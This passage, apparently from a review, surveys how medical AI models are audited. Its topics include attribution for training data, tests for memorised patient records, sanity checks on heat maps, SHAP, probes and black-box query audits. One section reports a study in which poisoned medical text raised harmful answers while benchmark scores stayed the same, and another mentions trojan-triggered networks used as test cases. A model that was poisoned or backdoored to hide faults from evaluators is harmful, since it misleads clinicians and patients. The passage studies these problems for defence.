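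*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested this by planting a flaw to see whether the method would find it. The researchers added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep but left the test photographs alone, so looking at the test photographs could not have revealed the square. When they ranked the training photographs by influence, the sheep with the square ranked highest, and heat maps of those photographs marked the square.

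The same approach could find rulers in skin photographs even if nobody had recorded them, because the auditor would only need to look at the top-ranked pictures. However, a red square is much easier to recognise as irrelevant than a scanner setting, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work on subtler faults.

### Finding wrong labels in chest X-rays

Medical researchers have used attribution mainly to find labelling errors. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* scores each training image by its Shapley value, roughly the average change in the model's performance when the image is added to different subsets of the training data. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 chest X-rays, deciding each label by majority vote.

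| Images | Wrong labels | Wrongly labelled pneumonia | Wrongly labelled as free of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 least valuable | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| 100 most valuable | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 100 at random | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Checking the lowest-ranked images found three times as many errors as checking random ones, which saves radiologists' time. A high value did not guarantee a correct label. All 100 of the most valuable images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 5 of the random ones, so images may have scored highly partly because they belonged to the rarer class.

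Jørgensen and colleagues tested influence functions on errors they had planted. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, they changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) to negative. They trained a ResNet18 on the altered data and calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the model got wrong. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, one cut-off flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On the X-rays, the changed images tended to score higher, but the separation was much weaker, perhaps partly because they had computed H for the last layer only. The method also needs correct test labels, since it starts from the model's mistakes. If a hospital's test labels miss the same patients as its training labels, the ranking will flag the wrong images.

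*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing the outputs of models that take both images and text to specific regions and phrases in their training examples. Across tasks that included chest X-rays, removing the image from the input could nearly reverse the ranking of influential training examples (a rank correlation of −0.797, where −1 is a complete reversal). A list of influential examples for a radiology answer therefore depends heavily on whether the method takes the image into account. The two chest X-ray models were right only about 43% and 45% of the time, so the study is still some way from auditing a model that a hospital would use.

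### False medical text that ordinary tests miss

Attribution starts from an output that someone already finds suspicious, but Alber and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 how a fault can go unnoticed. They simulated an attack by placing false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false material made up 0.001% of the training data, or 10,000 words per billion, and that harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

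A corrupted model can still score well, partly because few test questions may concern the subject of the false text. If five of a test's 1,000 questions do, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which nobody would notice. If none do, it loses nothing. A good score is evidence about the subjects in the test, and an attacker can choose others. Alber and colleagues also knew that their models were corrupted, whereas a hospital comparing two products would not know whether either was and would have to guess where to look.

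The proposed screening method works without access to the training data. It compares the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases, and filters out answers that conflict with it. It reached an F1 score of 85.7%. The method depends on people entering the relevant facts correctly, so it moves some of the expert work from reading answers to maintaining the graph. It would also catch false answers the model made up, whether or not anyone had tampered with the data.

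### Testing whether models reproduce patients' records

A model can also retain true information that it should not repeat. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models to make diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left identifying details in the records to see how much the models would reproduce. One model, Llama-3-Instruct-8B, reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information in 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. An automatic tool found the items, and people checked each one against the patient's notes. A manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped with the source text found 30 items the tool had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use.

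They also gave the model the beginning of a record and counted how often it continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) of the original. It did so in 2.3% of cases when given 50 tokens and in 28.2% when given 500. The same model without fine-tuning did so in 7.2% of cases when given 500 tokens, although it had presumably never seen the records. Hospital notes contain a lot of standard wording, so a match does not always mean that the model memorized the record.

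Fine-tuning raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. In a related model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so stopping when accuracy peaks does not prevent memorisation.

Memorization is harder to identify when records consist of codes rather than text, because a model may infer a patient's diagnosis from general medical knowledge. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) examined EHRMamba2, which generates sequences of medical codes. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database that researchers can obtain, so they knew which patients were in its training data. They removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition, had the model continue the record many times,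 and flagged patients for whom more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition. They flagged no patients when the model received only a patient's age, but when it received 50 codes, they flagged 23 for infectious disease, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental health.

Someone then has to decide which flagged outputs reflect memorised training data. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues considered this a reasonable inference. They were more worried by another case, in which the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and almost no other recorded information. Both judgements require medical knowledge, and the second is debatable, since doctors also associate repeated falls with drinking.

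One paper proposes changing the patient's age and running the model again. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have been recalling one person's record. The paper also tested whether the model's confidence in a record reveals that the patient was in the training data. Across 10,000 records, confidence did not differ significantly between patients who were in the training data and patients who were not.

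Stibbe and colleagues avoided the need for medical judgement by training a model on patient records that each ended with a random label, A or B. Nothing about a patient's health predicts the label, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising it. The AUC for recovering the label was at best 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for patients outside it. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, the AUC for those patients reached 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

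Their other tests used a model without the labels. Given part of a record, it reconstructed the next 100 tokens at most 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others. They also took 300 training patients and 300 other patients with depression, and gave the model just enough of each record to be unique among the training records. The depression diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. The similar rates do not rule out memorisation, because the diagnosis often comes too late in a record for the continuation to reach.

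The Yale result looks much worse than this one, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Stibbe and colleagues' model had 49.5 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the other model, and was trained on codes instead of notes, from more than twenty times as many patients. Li and colleagues did find that memorisation increases with model size. A hospital can therefore infer little about one model from a reassuring result for another.

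### What developers disclose and what outsiders can infer

Developers often disclose only some of the data behind a medical model. Li and colleagues could test two medical language models, Meditron and Me-LLaMA, on text from their medical training because the sources are known. Meditron learned from clinical guidelines and research articles, and Me-LLaMA from hospital notes in MIMIC-III. But both build on Llama 2, a general model from Meta. Meta has not released the data it used to fine-tune Llama 2 or Llama 3, though the fine-tuning data for the original LLaMA are accessible. The makers of a medical model may therefore know little more than an outsider about the general model it builds on. Among models of coded records, Tonekaboni and colleagues chose EHRMamba2 partly because other released models learned from private data. Soham Gadgil, a researcher at the University of Washington, told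 UW News in 2025 that many developers have no incentive to be transparent, because good benchmark scores are enough to get a model adopted.

An auditor without access to the training data can still compare models. Meditron had extra training on MEDLINE, a database of medical abstracts, yet it reproduced 30-token stretches of the abstracts about as often as Llama 2 did (0.50% against 0.51%). Li and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may already have seen the abstracts. But on the clinical guidelines, Meditron's rate was 10.5% and Llama 2's was 1.2%.

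The researchers also removed one answer option from multiple-choice medical exam questions and asked the models to supply it. On questions from the MedMCQA collection, Llama 3 reproduced the missing option in 14.2% of cases and the original LLaMA in 6.0%. LLaMA's fine-tuning data do not include these questions, so its 6.0% roughly indicates how often a model can guess the missing option. The comparison cannot show whether Llama 3 had seen the questions or simply knows more medicine and guesses better.

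Li and colleagues got a clearer result for PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, by fine-tuning a version of it themselves. On MedQA, another collection of exam questions, the released model continued with 30 tokens of the original text in 18.2% of cases. Their own version did so in 3.0%, similar to other models trained on the same questions. They suspect that the makers trained the released model on the questions for too long. But Li and colleagues used their own fine-tuning procedure, so the gap shows that the released model is unusual, not what its makers did differently.

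## Heat maps, feature scores and internal signals tested against known answers

An inspector who has a trained model but not its training data can still compute which parts of an input influenced an output, or examine the signals inside the network. These methods return a result for every input, whether or not the result reflects what the model computes. Checking them requires cases where part of the answer is known. Researchers studying COVID-19 models created such cases by editing X-rays.

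### Letters on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had usually taken the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the rest from another, so any consistent difference between the collections also separated the infected patients from the others. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this design to find out what such models learn. Their X-rays of infected patients came from a collection of 408, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the others came from ChestX-ray14.

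The models did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also remained with simpler models. Differences between the collections were the best remaining explanation, but the external test did not show which differences mattered.

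Heat maps suggested several image features that may have influenced the predictions. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters labelling the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each image collection. Others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.

To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient. That rise multiplies the odds by about a million, which would turn a predicted risk of one in a million into about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, none produced a larger fall and four produced a larger rise. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where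 they tended to appear in infected patients' images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures are for single X-rays, so they show that such features could dominate a prediction but not how often they did.

The external data showed that something was wrong, the heat maps narrowed down where to look, and the edits confirmed two of the suspected shortcuts. But the external test would have missed any shortcut that also worked at the new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If infected patients are more often male in both collections, a model that recognises sex will keep some of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, but they inferred this without measuring how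 much these other features contributed.

Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many X-rays. A doctor who sees one heat map next to one patient's X-ray does not have the others to compare it with.

A heat map also can't mark a particular spot when the misleading feature covers the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for such features with networks that were each designed to detect one kind. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This fits the idea that medical expertise helps, although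 the collections probably differed in other ways too.

### How gradients become a heat map

An image network computes a score S for each label. The simplest heat map shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. If the score is 2x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient is (2, 0.1), and the map highlights the first pixel more strongly than the second.

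The gradient can miss a feature that the model depends on. Suppose that brightening a spot from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, and that brightening it further has no effect. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is 0, although the score would fall to 0 without the spot. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real image:

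IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. The spot gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the score. The result depends on the baseline. DeGrave and colleagues averaged over many baselines, all X-rays of uninfected patients, so their maps show what made an image's score differ from those patients' scores.

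Grad-CAM uses the grid of signals in the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In DenseNet-121, a network that many X-ray studies use, a 320-pixel image becomes a 10-by-10 grid, so the map is coarse. Networks of this type average the grid to produce the score. As Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the cells of the underlying map therefore average to the score, apart from a constant. Four cells with values of 6, 2, 0 and −4 would contribute (6 + 2 + 0 − 4)/4 = 1 to the score, but Grad-CAM would display the 6 and the 2 and leave out the −4.

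### Scrambling a model's weights

Researchers used to choose between heat-map methods largely by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test with a known answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back, and recomputed the heat map after each step. Since a network with random weights has learned nothing, a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the original network learned.

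They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared these networks' heat maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines in a picture without a trained model.

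Randomising the model's weights scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for and against the label, but the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

This affects how reliable the COVID-19 heat maps are as evidence. DeGrave and colleagues used a method related to Integrated Gradients, and a white letter on a dark background might stand out in such a map even if it had no effect on the model's output. The letter swap is much stronger evidence because it measures that output directly.

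Weight randomisation has since become a routine check. When Chapagai and colleagues (2026) randomised the final layer of their X-ray networks, the new Grad-CAM maps had a correlation with the originals of 0.030 for a DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, so both networks passed. Newer methods can still fail, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one called SplitLRP stayed almost identical (a rank correlation of about 1.00) when the last three layers were randomised. The paper also notes published criticism of tests that randomise a network from the top down.

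Researchers do not always apply the check strictly. *LAYER* (2025), which explains a model of low back pain in terms of layers of tissue, treats the check as passed if average saliency drops significantly after randomisation. A map could become fainter and still mark the same places, so comparing the patterns would have been more informative.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as necessary but not sufficient. A heat map that passes them depends on the model's weights but may not help anyone judge a diagnosis.

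### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Radiologists' outlines of disease on X-rays are another known answer for testing heat maps. Saporta and colleagues found in 2022 that heat maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the vision transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

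The results varied greatly between findings. The DenseNet's maps hit the target in 96.4% of cases of an enlarged heart at the hospital that supplied the training data, but in only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Vietnam. The heart fills much of the picture, so even an uninformative map would often hit it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), whose tests include chest X-rays, suggests that bigger networks may not solve the problem.

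A miss may mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map correctly shows the model relying on something outside the outline. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate these causes using 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. Dense breast tissue looks white, as many tumours do, and can hide them. Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of the others. A randomly placed point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits do not explain the gap.

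About half of the gap came from the kinds of cancer in each group. More of the cancers in dense breasts were clusters of tiny calcium specks, and the maps did worse on these. The remaining difference of 7.6 hits per 100 cancers was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Jaheen then filled in each cancer using the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the model's score with the fall from filling in other parts of the breast. The cancers made less difference in dense breasts, so the models relied on them less there. Maps from networks with random weights showed no such gap between dense and other breasts. Some of the poorer maps therefore probably reflected weaknesses in the models accurately. An inspector with only the heat maps and the outlines could not have known this.

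Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a strange-looking heat map is a sign of a wrong diagnosis, using 25,554 X-rays from Stanford (the training hospital) and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the picture. They compared this with the model's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold for a flag. The table gives the AUC of each measure for separating the DenseNet's correct flags from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

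| Hospital | Model's confidence | Heat map's focus on the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital (US) | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford (US) | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi (Vietnam) | 0.685 | 0.618 |

Adding the heat-map measure to a warning system based on confidence did not help at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's warnings worse. At the training hospital, maps focused on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, so the system learned to treat focused maps as a sign of error, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer errors. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most focused maps reduced it to 50.3%.

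Chapagai and colleagues explain that both confident false alarms and correct flags come from strong evidence somewhere in the chest. Their measure does not distinguish one part of the chest from another, so a radiologist might notice errors that it misses, though they did not test this with readers. The labels at the training hospital came from written reports, and some apparent false alarms there were probably real findings. But the measure also added nothing useful on the Stanford and Hanoi data, which panels of radiologists had labeled.

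### Shapley feature scores

Records and text come as separate items, such as a blood test or a word, so inspectors can give each item a score instead of drawing a map. Many use SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. The previous section described this value as a way of scoring training images. For a single prediction, it is a feature's average contribution to the output over every order in which one could add the features:

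φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S.

Suppose a model reads a surgical note and predicts whether the patient will go home the next day. It puts the probability of discharge at 20% without the words "home" and "tomorrow", 30% with only "home", 40% with only "tomorrow", and 80% with both. With two features, each factorial weight equals ½. Adding "home" first raises the probability by 10 points, and adding it after "tomorrow" raises it by 40, so its Shapley value is ½(10 + 40) = 25 points. The value for "tomorrow" is ½(20 + 50) = 35 points. The two values add up to the full rise of 60 points.

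Deleting a feature with a large score does not always change the prediction much. If either word alone could raise the probability to 80%, each would get ½(60 + 0) = 30 points, but deleting just one of them would leave the prediction at 80%. An inspector who deletes one suspicious word and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

The inspector also has to decide how to remove a feature. Blanking out a word or replacing a blood test result with values from other patients may produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. The number of feature sets also doubles with each added feature, so for a long note software can only sample some of them.

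### Words that give away a discharge

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to look for text that leaks the outcome. They had the notes from 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery, 438 of which ended the day after the operation. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on clinical text, to predict next-day discharge. Although they had removed notes written too late, "discharge" and the abbreviation "dc" were among the highest-scoring words. Staff often write on the day of surgery that they expect a patient to leave the next day, and they learn nothing new from a model that repeats this.

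The researchers blanked out high-scoring words in the training notes that were also on a list of discharge-related terms, then retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged.

| | AUC | Share of flagged patients who went home next day | Share of next-day discharges found | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 61% | 68% | 0.093 |
| Retrained model | 0.85 | 66% | 57% | 0.071 |

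The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The retrained model's probabilities were more accurate, but it missed more patients who were about to leave. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, it found 57 and raised about 29 false alarms, while the original model found 68 and raised about 43.

These figures do not establish that removing the leaking words caused the change. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test blanking out random words, which might also have made the model more cautious. They add that some of the leaking words may reflect legitimate planning, and that the model may infer a blanked word from the rest of the sentence. In their example, they blank only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled".

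The word list is a further limit, because a leaking phrase missing from it would not have been removed, however high its SHAP score. This may have mattered here. The paper describes its input as notes from the day of surgery, but for patients who stayed longer it excludes only notes from the day before discharge onwards. If later notes remained, a phrase such as "second day after surgery" would show that the patient had not gone home the day after the operation. Someone who knows how the ward writes its notes and how the researchers selected them could look for such phrases among the high-scoring words.

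### Information inside a model that it may not use

Heat maps and Shapley scores assign importance to parts of an input. Other methods, such as small classifiers called probes, analyze the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can identify patients' recorded race from X-rays, which raised the worry that diagnostic models might treat patients differently by race. The result shows only that the images contain this information. A probe could test whether a particular diagnostic model also encodes race in its activations, but the model might do so without its diagnoses depending on race.

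Suppose a network's last layer contains two signals, h₁ for a shadow on the lung and h₂ for the patient's recorded race, and the diagnostic score is 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can read race perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ doesn't change the score. If the score were 3h₁ + 0.5h₂, it would depend on race, but the probe would give the same result. The probe therefore can't show whether a network uses the information it contains, and the G-AUDIT study left that question open for its skin network.

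To find out whether a model uses some information, an inspector has to change it and observe the output. DeGrave and colleagues could do this for the letters by cutting and pasting, but there is no single patch to swap for race. One alternative is activation patching, in which the inspector runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen internal signal with its value from another input, and measures how the output changes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that such replacements can put a network into a state no real input would produce. The choice of measure can also change which components seem important. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different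 to compare.

Probes can also represent something other than the intended feature. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) examines concept activation vectors, the directions in a network's activations that TCAV uses to represent features such as spiky edges. Nicolson found that the vectors for two concepts can become entangled, that a vector can depend on where in the image the feature appeared, and that vectors for the same concept may have different effects in different layers. These problems also affected a melanoma task. For example, if most photographs with rulers show cancers, a vector meant to represent rulers may partly represent cancer. Nicolson recommends checking several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts, which requires someone who knows which concepts should be related.

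A sparse autoencoder does not need the inspector to name a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, of which only a few may be active at once. Its training minimises

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where a is the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. People, or another model, then look at the inputs that activate each feature and give it a name.

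A feature's name can be misleading. Lan and colleagues describe features that seem to represent a concept but stay inactive in some cases where the concept is present, because a more specific feature has absorbed those cases. For example, a feature named "pneumothorax" might stay inactive whenever a separate feature for "pneumothorax with a chest drain" is active. Someone who looked only at the images that activated the first feature would not notice the missing cases. Lan and colleagues recommend counting how many known examples a feature misses, then changing the feature to see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

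Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to test whether people learn anything useful from such methods. Nicolson developed TextCAVs, which creates concept vectors from written descriptions instead of labelled example images. He applied it to networks with planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give the wrong label, and showed that its list of top concepts could help to detect them. Crowd-workers tried to identify the triggers from such lists. These networks classified everyday photographs, and the crowd-workers knew that there was something to find. Nicolson also used TextCAVs on a chest X-ray model, but an engineer examining such a model does not know whether it has a flaw.

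### Models that are readable by construction

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. She added that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for records whose features already have a meaning. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is readable.

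A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. They were slightly less accurate on one of the pneumonia datasets and considerably less on the other. In the discharge study, logistic regression on coded records reached an AUC of 0.91, above the language model's 0.88 on the notes. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read, reached 0.95, which is 0.04 higher than logistic regression. Developers cannot know how large the difference would be on their own data without training both.

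*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) offers some support for Rudin from biology. It describes iterative random forests, which combine many decision trees and extract simple rules that keep appearing when the data change slightly. On one task, predicting how human cells process RNA, the method improved the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.44 for an ordinary random forest to 0.51, which shows that making a model easier to interpret need not make it less accurate. But the forest itself is still too large to read, and Sanchez and Yu's standards for judging such methods grew out of developing this one.

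Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, because the weight of a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. Some developers therefore build networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. Nicolson tested this approach with sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy. Other developers build networks that show how much each patch of the image contributes to the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one such network, whose maps changed when the researchers randomised its weights.

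Chapagai and colleagues' results suggest that knowing how much each grid cell contributed to a model's score is not enough to judge its diagnosis. In their DenseNet, the cells' contributions added up exactly to the score, so the last step involved no approximation. But the network had already turned the pixels into unnamed signals, and the researchers could not tell from the cell that contributed most whether the diagnosis was right.

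In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 82.2% relied only on post-hoc explanations, and only 5.7% used models designed to be readable. Only 193 studies reported any validation; 104 of those relied on review by experts or users, and 10 on quantitative measures. Expert approval alone cannot show that an explanation accurately reflects how a model reached its output.

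A better-designed review lets the experts disagree with the method. Sanchez and Yu describe a study of an inherited heart-muscle disease that used iterative random forests to find candidate genes and pairs of genes that might act together. Cardiovascular biologists reviewed the candidates without knowing their rankings, and the researchers had mixed in some middling candidates and some random ones. If the biologists had found the random pairs just as convincing, their approval of the top-ranked pairs would have been weak evidence for the method.

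## Questioning risk models through their predictions alone

A hospital that can only send queries to a commercial risk model can still audit it by behavioural probing. The model's inputs are named variables, so the auditor can change one by entering a different number.

### How a query audit works

Suppose a hospital audits a model that predicts whether a stroke patient will die within six months. The auditor enters a 70-year-old man who is fully alert, and the model returns a risk of 20%. The auditor then enters the same man as drowsy, and the risk rises to 38%. For a healthier patient, the same change raises the risk from 5% to 11.5%. The increases are 18 and 6.5 percentage points, but both are a rise of 0.9 in log-odds. Auditors therefore compare changes in log-odds, so they can recognize when the model applies the same effect to patients with different starting risks.

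Repeating the change for many patients and averaging the differences gives the direction of the effect. Doctors know that drowsiness after a stroke is a bad sign, so a negative average would need explaining, as the asthma term did.

The auditor raises a measurement such as blood pressure a little at a time and looks for jumps in the predicted risk. If the prediction falls from 20% to 8% between 179 and 180 mmHg, a drop of about 1 in log-odds, the cause is probably in the model or its data, because a patient's actual risk does not change that abruptly.

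Some faults affect only patients with a combination of findings. Suppose the model gives these log-odds to four patients who are otherwise alike:

| | Full visual field | Half of visual field lost |
|---|---|---|
| Man | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Woman | −1.8 | −2.0 |

Being a woman adds 0.2 to the log-odds when vision is normal, and losing half the visual field adds 0.8 for a man. If these effects added up, a woman with the visual loss would have log-odds of −1.0, a risk of 27%, but the model predicts −2.0, or 12%. Checking vision alone might not reveal this, because if half the patients are women, the average effect of the visual loss is still positive, at 0.3. The auditor has to check combinations of inputs, and a model with 25 inputs has 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three.

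The auditor can then summarise the model's behaviour in a surrogate model, a readable formula that reproduces its predictions as closely as possible:

log-odds ≈ b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cⱼ max(xⱼ − kⱼ, 0) + Σ dᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The first sum gives each input a fixed weight. A term in the second sum has no effect until its input passes a threshold k. For example, 0.03 × max(age − 70, 0) adds nothing at age 65 and 0.3 at age 80. The third sum covers pairs of inputs. R² is a common measure of the surrogate's faithfulness. It is the share of the variation in the original model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match.

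Surrogates can help even when the auditor cannot query the model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used existing records that opaque models had already scored. They trained one readable model to imitate the scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then looked for differences between the two. None of their four datasets was medical. One concerned COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a statistical test suggested that the public data lacked at least one important input that COMPAS uses. This method would probably not have flagged the asthma pattern, because the pattern appeared in both the model's predictions and the recorded deaths.

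### Vital signs that barely change the prediction

An ordinary script can run a query audit. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They took records of survivors with healthy values, varied one vital sign across the range found in the data, and kept everything else unchanged.

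One neural network predicted an average risk of 5% for patients with dangerously fast breathing, below the 22% at which it should have raised an alarm. Its predictions hardly changed with blood sugar or oxygen levels. Another network predicted a much higher chance of survival for a patient with a severe brain injury than for one with a moderate injury. For any given measurement, logistic regression responded to values that were too high or too low, but never both, as expected from a formula that gives each measurement a fixed weight. The three models detected between 22% and 38% of the test cases in which a single vital sign was critical.

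These percentages depend on what counts as a correct answer. The team labelled invented patients as deaths if their vital signs stayed in a critical range. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the researchers inferred the other labels from published normal ranges. Many real patients with very high blood sugar survive, so a low predicted risk of death for them is not necessarily wrong. Some of the invented patients are implausible, since someone who barely breathes for two days would not keep a normal oxygen level. The flat responses are better evidence than the percentages because they show, without relying on labels, that a model's predictions don't depend on a vital sign, at least in patients who are otherwise healthy.

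### A blinded test on stroke models

Pias and colleagues did not know in advance what was wrong with their models, so they could not tell how many flaws they had missed. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a test with planted flaws, using OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra as the auditor.

They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries from 1991 to 1996. On the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995, they trained models to predict either death within six months or a combined outcome of death or dependency on others. They used four kinds of model for each outcome: logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network, and an explainable boosting machine, a generalized additive model like the 2015 pneumonia model. All eight models had an AUC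 of about 0.79 on the 7,686 patients who joined later.

Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

| Planted flaw | Change in log-odds | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1 for 6% to 13% of patients | Women who had lost half their visual field | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Effect turned into its negative | Drowsiness lowers the risk | 21 of 24 |
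| Implausible step | +1 or −1 above a cut-off | Risk drops above 179 mmHg | 24 of 24 |

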